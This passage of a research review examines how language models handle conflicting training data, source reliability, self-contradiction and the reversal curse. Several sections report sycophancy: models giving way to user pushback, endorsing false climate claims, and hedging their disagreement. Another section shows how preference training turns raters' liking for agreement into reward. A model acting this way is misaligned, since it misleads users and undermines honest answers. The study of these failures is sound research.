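The low scores don't show that the models preferred the false answer. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still got 65% of the probability split between it and the wrong answer picked out by the pattern. The score fell below 50% because the remaining wrong answers also received some probability. Krestnikov's data can't rule out that the model was just less sure of its arithmetic, which could produce the same score.

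One consistent false rule did worse than the correct one. It changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left all the later steps correct. The correct solutions got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

Krestnikov tested the contrast on ordinary prose by altering the names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In the systematic version, France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. In the random version, each name became an arbitrary name of the same type. Models trained on an even mixture of original and systematically altered text did not filter out the substitutions. They rated the original more probable in only 46 to 49% of new pairs, without correction for length. With random substitutions, they rated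 the original more probable in about 70% of pairs. This does not show a preference for truth, because a paragraph has a huge number of possible random alterations, and a model that merely copied frequencies would rate the original more probable in nearly every pair.

How often each side appears still matters a great deal. When 60% of the training solutions followed one false rule, a small model rated the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when 80% of the solutions followed the rule. Being more frequent helps errors less when they are random. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model with 86 million parameters still gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone.

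These results come from a single-author preprint on small models, trained mostly on artificial mathematics. One model with 413 million parameters and an older design showed almost no preference for correct answers, even over random errors (51.2%). Still, the experiments suggest that training on raw text may partly filter out scattered errors but not a coherent false system.

### Trusting a style or a source

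The right and wrong solutions in Krestnikov's corpora looked alike, but claims on the internet come from different sources, which a model might learn to tell apart. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that most pretraining text has no record of its origin, so a model has to distinguish sources largely by surface style.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects which of two conflicting claims a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as dates of birth, universities and employers. Five biographies in one style presented the first set, and five in another style presented the second. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all the biographies, then checked which version of each fact it rated more probable.

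The model favored the newspaper version over the novelistic one for 63.9% of facts, and over the social media version for 60.7%. It favored well-spelled biographies over misspelled ones for 59.5% of facts, and had no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. Each side had the same number of biographies and one version of each fact, so a model that only copied frequencies would favor each side 50% of the time, and the objection to pairwise tests does not apply. Similarity to the test sentences does not explain the result either, since the model still favored the newspaper version when the test sentences sounded like a novel. Between newspapers and novels, it favored the newspaper version for 80% of dates of birth but only 55% of employers.

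The people did not exist, so none of these facts was true, and Li and colleagues had found a preference for a style. They suspected that models acquire it because formal texts agree more often with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they added neutrally worded biographies of some of the people, each agreeing with either the newspaper or the novel, and measured the preference on other people. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the biographies agreed with both styles equally often, and reversed when they agreed with the novels nine times out of ten.

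The model therefore learned which style usually agreed with other texts, and it used that to choose between claims that appeared equally often. This is more than counting how often each claim appeared, but it still relies on a majority, so the same process will favor an unreliable source if most of the other texts are wrong. The researchers manipulated agreement only during fine-tuning, so it remains a hypothesis that pretraining creates the preference in the same way.

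A model already has associations with the styles of newspapers and novels. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) avoided these associations by marking sources with meaningless strings of letters. Its training text gave famous people aliases. For example, a definition might state that "xyz" means Cleopatra, and separate question-and-answer texts would report that xyz was a queen. Definitions that began with one marker string always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the text, while those that began with a second marker string never did.

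The next stage trained the model only on correct definitions of new aliases. A third of the definitions carried the reliable string, a third the unreliable one, and a third a new string. The model then answered questions about the people behind the aliases better when the definition had carried the reliable string than when it had carried the unreliable one. Nothing in the second stage favored either of these strings, so the difference came from what the model had learned about the two sources in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant, and in the Pythia models it became noticeable from about 1 billion parameters.

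This reliance on the source can override the evidence. When the researchers weakened the link so that each string was a correct guide only 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions from the usually reliable source better than true ones from the usually unreliable source. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with the unfamiliar string than on those with the reliable string, a result that remains unexplained. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also say that they have no conclusive explanation for the effect as a whole and have shown it only on toy datasets. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the effect as the model inferring a source's reliability from earlier training data.

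A later experiment with more realistic text found little sign of such trust. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents that presented a false claim as fact. The models accepted the claim to the same degree whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened acceptance somewhat on some tests. Acceptance depended more on whether the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim directly.

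This isn't a strict replication, and it doesn't refute the earlier finding. Each rewrite changed the whole set of documents, so, unlike in the experiments with styles and strings, the training texts never set a credible source against a dubious one. The result still suggests that a model can learn a false claim without a prestigious source if enough texts repeat it consistently. Repetition also matters when the conflicting claims are in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models tend to favor the claim from the more credible source, but that repeating the other source's claim can change which one they favor.

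### Truthful and untruthful speakers

Trusting a particular source helps a model only with the topics that source covers. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models also group sources together. If reliable authors on different subjects share features, such as a formal style, a model can treat them as one kind of speaker, a truthful persona. It could then apply that persona to subjects it has never seen a particular author write about.

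Their first test used questions that invite popular misconceptions. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to some of these questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The proportion of answers that another model classified as truthful rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%. Human judges found a similar change. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help.

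Since the training answers contained no information about the test questions, the model must have learned something more general, but it may not have been truthfulness. Joshi and colleagues note that many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a different set of misconceptions, the model improved only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

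In their second test, they controlled the training text completely by training small transformers on equations with made-up operators. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, such as addition and subtraction, and a label at the start of each equation identified its author. In one corpus, two authors were usually right about all four operators and a third was usually wrong about all four. In the other, each of the three authors was right about two operators. Both corpora also contained authors who used only three of the operators.

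The experiment tested what the model would predict when one of these authors used the fourth operator. After training on the first corpus, the model predicted that an author who had been right three times would be right again. After training on the second, it predicted that the same author would be wrong, because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about that operator. A model can therefore generalize truthfulness from one topic to another, but only if truthful authors resemble each other more than they resemble other authors.

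Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out why text prediction would reward this grouping. In their toy corpus, each passage makes two statements, which are either both correct or both random errors. A model that recognizes the first as an error can stop expecting the second to be correct. If a fraction $\rho$ of the passages is correct and there are very many possible errors, recognizing which kind of passage it is reading lowers the model's loss on the second statement by

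$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. For $\rho = 0.8$ this comes to 0.72 bits. The small transformers they trained first memorized the individual facts and only later learned to separate true passages from false ones.

"True" in this corpus means only that an answer is the usual one for its subject, and the errors are random. But identifying the kind of passage would reduce the loss by exactly the same amount if all the false passages followed one coherent false system. A model that couldn't identify the kind of passage would have to split its prediction between the true answer and the false one, with an expected loss of $H(\rho)$ bits. A model that could identify it would predict either answer with certainty. So the objective rewards a model for recognizing authors who follow the same false system and predicting their mistakes.

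### Where the competing answers end up

To imitate both authors who are usually right and authors who are usually wrong, a model needs to have both the true and the false answer available. Joshi and colleagues tested for both in their arithmetic model's internal activations just before it answered. Simple classifiers could recover the true answer at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author had written the equation. Answers to an unrelated operation, used as a control, were much harder to recover. The model apparently computed both answers and then gave the one that fit the author.

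Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied four larger pretrained models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They trained each model further on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that changed one fact, such as their university. They trained a second copy of each model on only one biography per person. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers read off what the model would have predicted at each layer.

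Both copies became steadily more confident through the middle layers. In the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the copy trained without conflicts kept becoming more confident in its answer, while the copy trained with conflicts became less certain, spreading its probability over competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. So even when two texts differ in only one fact, the models tend to keep both versions of that fact.

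Pham and colleagues then tried to resolve the conflict by copying the internal values of one layer from the conflict-free model into the other model. For the best layer, this switched the answer in 21 to 67% of cases, depending on the model, but in only 14 to 43% with texts about real subjects. They found no single mechanism that handles conflicts in general, and suggest that separate circuits may store the competing facts.

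Joshi and colleagues suggest that if a model already contains both answers, fine-tuning for truthfulness only has to change which one it picks and need not teach it a new one. But the rejected answer may stay in the weights, where a different prompt could bring it out again.

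## How often models contradict themselves after ordinary fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning scores a model's answers one at a time, so any consistency it creates between them is a side effect. To measure that effect, researchers can ask a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version the same questions. This requires open models, because companies usually don't release the pretrained versions of their commercial models. With commercial models, outside researchers can only count how often the finished product contradicts itself.

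### The same models before and after fine-tuning

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, the 2024 study in which coherence rose somewhat with model size, includes three such pairs, all released by the French company Mistral in 2023 and 2024. Each test case had three statements: a general one ("a bird has a wing"), a link ("a blackbird is a bird") and a conclusion ("a blackbird has a wing"). When a model accepted the general statement and the link, the researchers checked whether it also accepted the conclusion. They also checked the reverse, whether a model that denied the conclusion also denied the general statement. The scores before and after fine-tuning were as follows.

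| | Correct answers | Accepts the conclusion | Passes the reverse check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 86.8% → 86.8% | 76.0% → 76.0% | 80.7% → 80.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 86.4% → 86.7% | 73.7% → 74.3% | 79.4% → 79.6% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87.9% → 87.7% | 83.5% → 85.7% | 88.1% → 89.6% |

The tie in the first row may be a copying error. The two versions of Mistral 7B received differently worded prompts and answered about 2,000 questions each, yet they match to the last digit on all six measures that the paper gives for this test. The other two models accepted the conclusion slightly more often after fine-tuning, by 0.6 and 2.2 points. Even the larger gain could be chance, because there were at most 696 usable cases, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.5 points. Size made more difference than fine-tuning. The larger Mixtral model scored 10 to 11 points higher than the smaller one,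 with or without fine-tuning.

The best-known chat models of the time were no more coherent than the larger Mixtral. GPT-4 accepted 84.7% of the conclusions that followed from its other answers, and Claude 3 Opus accepted 84.0%.

Fine-tuning changed the Mistral models far more on another test in the same paper, which measured whether they pursue a helpful aim. A model asked for advice about saving money chose among five suggestions, such as drawing up a budget. The researchers then added that the user had already drawn up a budget, and checked whether the model switched to another acceptable suggestion. Pretrained Mistral 7B did so in 25% of cases, compared with at most 16% for random choices. Fine-tuning raised its figure to 84%, and raised Mixtral 8x7B's from 55% to 94%.

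However, four worked examples in the prompt raised the pretrained Mixtral 8x7B to 91%. The pretrained model could already act as a helpful adviser, and fine-tuning mostly made that its default behaviour. This fits the view that fine-tuning selects one character from the many a pretrained model can imitate. But in these models, fine-tuning did little to make the character's factual statements follow from one another.

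### The influence of a stray sentence

Fine-tuning helps more when other text in the prompt causes the problem. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) asked models simple factual questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?", sometimes with an extra sentence in front. That sentence was either true and about something else ("Paris is part of France") or false and about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"). They compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B (2024), Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

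| | No extra sentence | True sentence about something else | False sentence about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, pretrained | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1, pretrained | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

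Each drop in accuracy is also a minimum rate of contradiction, because the model must have answered at least that share of the questions correctly without the sentence and incorrectly with it. With the false sentence, the minimum for Llama 3.1 was 57% before fine-tuning and 24% after. The true sentence is a cleaner test, because it contains no information about the answer. It lowered the pretrained models' accuracy by 13 to 49 points, and the fine-tuned models' by no more than 7. Part of this improvement probably comes from fine-tuned models treating the question as something to answer, whereas pretrained models may just continue the pattern of the text.

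Fine-tuning mainly stopped the extra sentence from displacing the right answer, and hardly changed the underlying tendency to repeat the prompt. Liu and Chu found that before fine-tuning, Gemma 2 was on average about 11 times likelier to produce each token of the sentence when the prompt contained it. After fine-tuning, it was 10 times likelier. For Llama 3.1, both figures were a little over 8. Much of this increase comes from a few of the models' attention heads. Switching off 2 to 4% of the heads reduced the average increase across the six models from about 7.5 times to 3 times.

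Opinions were less stable than facts. Liu and Chu asked the same models 130 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is to them. They then inserted an opinion on a different question, such as one about immigrants as neighbours, and asked again to check whether the model still took the same side. Fine-tuning lowered the average share of unchanged opinions for Gemma 2 (from 77% to 71%), barely changed it for Llama 3.1 (73% to 74%) and raised it for Mistral 7B (73% to 80%).

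These averages include a condition in which the inserted text was the model's own earlier answer to the same question. A model can do well in that condition by copying its prompt, and the pretrained models kept their supportive opinions there 99% of the time. Without that condition, fine-tuning raised the share of opinions that stayed the same from 69% to 73% for Gemma 2, from 65% to 67% for Llama 3.1 and from 64% to 74% for Mistral 7B. Even after fine-tuning, the models changed sides on 26 to 33% of questions after reading an opinion about something else. Some of these changes may be measurement errors, because a program classified each answer by its similarity to one statement for and one against, which is a crude way to classify hedged replies.

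### Asking the same question ten times

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, repeated the same prompt to look only at variation between runs. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in marketing and management journals and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. They ran the test in mid-2024 with GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and in mid-2025 with GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding.

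| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses answered correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses answered incorrectly all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

Cicek and colleagues reported consistency of 80.2% in 2024 and 86.8% in 2025. They don't explain the calculation, but each figure exactly equals the share of hypotheses ChatGPT got right all ten times plus the share it got wrong all ten times, so they appear to count any hypothesis that got the same answer every time. Press accounts have confused this with the share answered correctly all ten times. For example, Ammon News' *Study finds ChatGPT gets science wrong more often than you think* gave 73% as the share of consistent answers, which treats a hypothesis that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times as inconsistent.

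Unanimity over ten runs is a demanding standard. If a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all agree is

$$p^n + (1-p)^n$$

For $p = 0.95$ and $n = 10$ this is about 0.60. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time is therefore unanimous on only about 60% of questions, although two of its answers to the same question conflict less than 10% of the time. If all hypotheses were equally stable, a unanimity rate of 86.8% would mean that GPT-5 mini gave its usual answer 98.6% of the time. More likely, the model answered most hypotheses the same way almost every time and varied its answers on a minority.

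When GPT-5 mini gave the same answer ten times, that answer was correct for 84% of hypotheses (72.9 out of 86.8). When its answers were mixed, they were correct on average only a little over half the time, roughly the same as guessing. Disagreement between runs therefore revealed many of the unreliable answers, but not the one in six unanimous answers that were wrong.

Some of the consistency came from a bias toward answering "true". When the articles had found no support for a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini correctly called it false only 16.4% of the time. Even if it judged every supported hypothesis correctly, it could reach 80% accuracy overall only if at least 76% of the sample was supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have been perfectly consistent and at least 76% accurate, close to GPT-5 mini's accuracy.

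The study has some limitations. A hypothesis that one article failed to support may still be true. The two models also differ in much more than their fine-tuning, and neither was OpenAI's strongest at the time. Other products may differ too. *Jagged competencies* gave ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral the same prompts and texts over fifteen weeks and found significant differences in the models' consistency.

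### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes its wording but not its meaning. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report by UNESCO and University College London, tested up to 33 models in 13 languages. According to allAfrica (2026), the models answered 88.6% of climate questions correctly in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. If the questions were the same in each language, the models must, on average, have been right in English and wrong in Swahili on at least 10% of them. The rate of conflict could be higher, since a model may also be right only in Swahili or give a different wrong answer in each language.

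Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* adds the report's explanation that a model's answer depends on how much text it learned from in the prompt's language, and how good that text was, rather than being worked out first and then translated. One would expect this of a text predictor, because a prompt's language is a strong clue to who wrote it.

The language of the prompt also affects how models respond to users' opinions. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counted how often three models agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Neutral replies were the most common, but the proportions varied with language in all three models. The association was strongest for Claude, at about 0.35 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. Measures against sycophancy in newer models seemed to work better in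 English and other widely used languages, so fine-tuning that makes a model more consistent in English may help less in languages that are not widely used.

### Giving way to the user

Models contradict themselves more often when the user takes a side. *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, on seven chat models: GPT-3.5 (2022); GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B (all 2024); and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025). The researchers repeated false statements to the models over long conversations, and also argued with them more and more insistently.

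GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm a repeated falsehood and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models were more vulnerable on obscure topics. The researchers suggest that models resist better on topics that appear more in their training data, which would mean that their resistance depends partly on pretraining.

Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it, and then accepted it again within one conversation. Starting a new conversation can't explain these reversals, because the model's earlier answers were still in the prompt.

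Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, says the same flaws have gone unfixed during the three years the work took. The newest model on the study's list came out in early 2025, so the list doesn't support that claim for 2026.

DeepSeek-R1 scored as the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it often replied with sarcasm that the researchers could not reliably interpret. The result may therefore reflect the scoring more than the model. Users can also have trouble telling whether a model disagrees with them. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that models often answer a false claim ambiguously, burying their disagreement in affirmative phrases. In a study with 300 participants, the structure and phrasing of the disagreement were related to how well it corrected people's beliefs. A model can therefore keep its position throughout a conversation and still leave the user thinking that it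 agreed.

The UNESCO report challenged 15 models' correct answers about climate science, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence. All 15 models gave way at some point, and some eventually endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

News outlets have reported the report's most quoted figure in two ways. According to allAfrica, about eight in ten of the answers *that changed* did so at the first sign of disagreement. Hindustan Times made the much stronger claim that models moved away from correct facts eight out of ten times when users mildly disagreed. The overall fall in accuracy supports the weaker claim. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* gives a fall of 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated challenge, from a starting level of about 90%. If that fall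 consists of correct answers that changed, and eight in ten of them changed at once, then mild disagreement overturned between a quarter and a third of the correct answers, which is still a high failure rate on established science.

### How preference training can reward agreement

People tend to like answers that agree with them, and preference fine-tuning can turn this liking into a reward. A developer usually fits the reward model on the assumption that raters choose between two answers $A$ and $B$ according to the difference in their rewards:

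$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose a user states a false opinion, $A$ agrees with it, $B$ corrects it, and raters choose $A$ 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, so $e^{r_A-r_B} = 1.5$. In the next stage, the developer trains the language model for high reward but adds a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from its earlier behaviour. For the best possible model under this objective, the odds of the two answers change by a simple rule:

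$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(A)}{p_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}(A)}{p_{\text{old}}(B)}\times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that agreed with the false opinion 20% of the time before training would agree 94% of the time afterward. The numbers in this example are invented, and real training stops well short of the best possible model, but the example shows how a modest bias among raters can become a strong one in the model.

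This can happen even when raters aren't vain, because they may share the user's mistake or lack the time to check it. Users are also right about many things, so answers that agree with them are often correct, and a reward model can learn to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

Under a pointwise objective, the resulting contradictions cost the model nothing. If one user favours a policy and another opposes it, a model that agrees with both can earn a high reward in each conversation. (Some later training methods do compare the two answers.)

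According to IBTimes UK, the researchers behind the climate report similarly attribute sycophancy partly to rewards for agreeable and validating answers. Their experiment does not test this, because it examined only finished models. Preference training is unlikely to be the only cause. In Liu and Chu's experiment, a false sentence in the prompt misled the pretrained models more often than the fine-tuned ones. Preference training may strengthen or weaken this tendency to accept what the prompt says, depending on what the raters reward.

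### When a model should change its answer

A user who objects may be right, so a model should neither always keep its answer nor always change it. How much its confidence should fall depends on how sure it was and how informative the objection is. Suppose users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. A model that was 90% sure of its answer had odds of 9 to 1 that it was right. After the objection, the odds are 9 to 3, so it should be 75% sure and keep its answer. A model that was 60% sure should drop to 33% and change its answer.

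By this reasoning, a model that is 90% sure should change its answer after a bare objection only if users object more than nine times as often to its wrong answers as to its right ones. This seems unlikely for textbook climate science, which many people misunderstand. However, 90% is the models' average accuracy, and they may have changed their answers mostly on questions where they were less sure. Checking this would require a measure of confidence for each question, such as how often the model gives the same answer over repeated runs.

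The different kinds of challenge in the climate experiment should therefore be given different weight. "I don't think that's right" gives a model almost no evidence that its answer is wrong. A fabricated study gives a model that cannot look it up some reason to become less certain, though a better response would be to say that the study conflicts with everything else the model has learned. Models that changed their answers only at this stage gave the study too much weight, but they were not simply agreeing with the user.

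Researchers also need to know what a model says when nobody is challenging it. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes testing each model first with neutral questions in each language, then having a user challenge its answers. In some challenges the user says the model is wrong and tells it to reconsider, and in others the user only expresses doubt, without offering an alternative. The neutral questions help distinguish a model that abandons a correct answer from one that never had it.

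A fair test would also include objections to wrong answers, since a model that revises well should give up wrong answers much more readily than right ones. In the Arizona study, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of their errors when given a second opportunity, so they apparently had the right answer available when they gave the wrong one. But a model that gives way to any challenge would also correct its errors, so a perfect correction rate is a good sign only if the same prompt does not also make the model abandon its correct answers.

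### Stated probabilities and decisions

Recent models do much better on tests of whether their decisions fit what they say. Smolin and Wilder tested nine fine-tuned models, ranging from Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, to GLM-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, all from 2026. They predicted a model's other outputs on a case from one probability it had stated, and then from all the remaining outputs together. The single probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set for the best models, but was a considerably poorer predictor for weak ones.

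A stated probability can predict decisions well without matching them. Suppose a model acts on every case to which it gives at least 60%, and on no others. Its estimates would predict its actions perfectly, even if its instructions were to act on everything above 20%. Smolin and Wilder therefore checked whether models applied the right cut-off. They described the same decision in three ways: as an instruction to act above a certain probability, as a choice in which missing a real case costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins $r$ points or loses one. For anyone who simply maximizes the expected score, all three give the same cut-off:

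$$t = \frac{1}{r+1}$$

The values of $r$ were 2, 4, 9 and 19, giving cut-offs of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to these cut-offs, and its behaviour was nearly the same under all three descriptions. Weaker models' behaviour varied with the description, and they often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was described as a bet. This might again be caution rather than inconsistency.

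The comparison does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the strong and weak models also differ in size, pretraining data and how they reason, and Smolin and Wilder did not test the pretrained versions. They also supplied the relevant facts in each prompt, whereas the climate and hypothesis studies relied on what the models had learned in training.

A model whose estimates are coherent within one run can still give different estimates in another. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had two models from 2025, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case five separate times, and drew five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. They used 30 cases from each of the three fields. The preceding reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in these models' estimates, but this may not hold for the strongest models. The result also doesn't show how large the variation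 was, and half of it would hardly matter if a model's estimates all fell between 58% and 62%.

Decisions followed the same pattern. A model's stated probabilities predicted its decisions best when both came after the same reasoning. Probabilities stated after different reasoning about the same case still predicted the decisions better than chance, but usually less well. So a model's runs share much of their outlook, but their views diverge as they reason. Two runs can reach opposite decisions about the same patient, even though each decision fits the probability the model would have stated in that run.

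## Fine-tuning on logical relations between statements

A model fine-tuned on consistent texts can still fail to draw a simple consequence from them. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Afterwards the model could often answer questions about what Daphne Barrington had directed, but not about who had directed "A Journey Through Time".

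The training set had 30 facts in each order, with 30 paraphrases of every fact. When the texts put the description before the name, the largest GPT-3 model answered 96.7% of questions in the same order correctly and 0.1% of questions in the opposite order. When the name came first, it answered 50.0% of questions in the same order and none in the opposite order, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Adding paraphrases didn't help, and neither did adding other people whose facts appeared in both orders.

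The training objective explains why this can happen. The loss on a sentence "A is B" splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(\text{“A is B”}) = -\log p(\text{“A”}) - \log p(\text{“is B”}\mid\text{“A”})$$

Neither part contains the probability of A after the words "B is". The two sentences are different strings, and nothing in the objective links them.

Models can infer the reverse of a fact stated in the prompt, but they don't make this inference when they learn the fact in training. Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text, so this result is only suggestive.

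### Where the reversal curse stands now

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested plain next-token training on four datasets and found that it still scored close to 0% on reversed questions. Training models to fill in hidden words worked much better. The researchers tested this method on BERT, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, and Gemma 3, an ordinary left-to-right model. For Gemma 3, each training text began with a copy that had gaps, followed by the complete version. For the dataset of artificial symbols, they trained small models from scratch instead.

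| Reversed questions answered correctly | Reads in both directions | Left to right, with gapped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

All of these scores fell to zero when the gaps never covered the first name in the sentence. A model apparently has to be trained to predict A from B before it can answer a question that requires that prediction.

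Even the successful models seem to store the two directions as separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal values for a fact with those for its reverse and found them far apart. In Gemma 3, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or between two unrelated facts, though a more complicated link might still exist. If the two directions are separate, a later edit to one could leave the other unchanged, and the model would then contradict itself.

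An older remedy changes the training data instead. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Researchers were still proposing remedies in 2026, for example in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*.

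Reversing a true statement can make it false, since a daffodil is a flower but a flower need not be a daffodil. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task by a relation and its inverse, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of", and warns that a test that only swaps the names may treat an invalid inference as the correct answer.

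The reversal curse is also usually a gap in a model's beliefs rather than a contradiction. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) call a model coherent if the statements it assigns high probability to are compatible, so a model that names two different people as the first woman in space is incoherent. They call a model complete if it also assigns high probability to the consequences of those statements, so a model that can't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is incomplete.

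### Training paraphrases to agree

The simplest logical relation is equivalence. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, for instance "Homeland premiered on ..." and "Homeland originally aired on ...". The smaller version of BERT chose the same answer for only 58.5% of pairs of equivalent patterns, even though it was limited to a short list of suitable words.

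To improve this, they added a loss that compares the model's probabilities over the possible answers. If $Q_n$ and $Q_m$ are the probabilities after two equivalent wordings, the total loss is

$$\lambda\sum_{n<m}\left[D(Q_n\,\|\,Q_m)+D(Q_m\,\|\,Q_n)\right]+\text{gap-filling loss}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts. They trained on three relations and tested on 25 others.

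| | Same answer to both wordings | Right answer | Right in every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.2% | 45.6% | 27.3% |
| Both losses | 64.0% | 47.4% | 33.2% |
| Gap-filling loss only | 60.9% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| Paraphrase loss only | 80.8% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| Always the most common answer | 100% | 24.4% | 24.4% |

Consistency also improved on relations that the training had not covered, and accuracy rose slightly. However, nearly half of the improvement in consistency came from the extra fill-in-the-blank training. The trained model also did no better than the original on paraphrased reading comprehension questions.

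The paraphrase loss is zero for a model that gives the same answer to everything, and BERT moved in that direction when it was trained without the second loss (fourth row). Its consistency rose sharply, but its accuracy fell below that of a program that always gives the most common answer. BERT is tiny by present standards, and the scores in this section from before 2025 don't describe current models, but a loss that rewards only agreement would have the same flaw in a model of any size.

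### Making contradictory replies improbable

Another approach trains on examples of what a model should not say. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, used pairs of sentences from conversations that human annotators had helped to label as contradictory, neutral or entailing. About 110,000 contradictory pairs served as bad examples. For a bad reply $y$ to a conversation $x$, the loss is

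$$-\sum_t \log\left(1-p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

which grows as the model gives the reply's tokens more probability. This penalizes harmless words in the reply too, so the model also trains on good replies with the ordinary loss.

They then checked whether the model gave more probability to an acceptable reply than to a contradictory one, using pairs that were not in the training set. When the acceptable reply was neutral, the original model preferred it only 18% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training raised the figure to 78%. With full conversations as context, it rose from 36.8% to 69.8%. The original model scored so low because contradictory replies tend to reuse the words of the sentence they contradict, which makes them look like good continuations.

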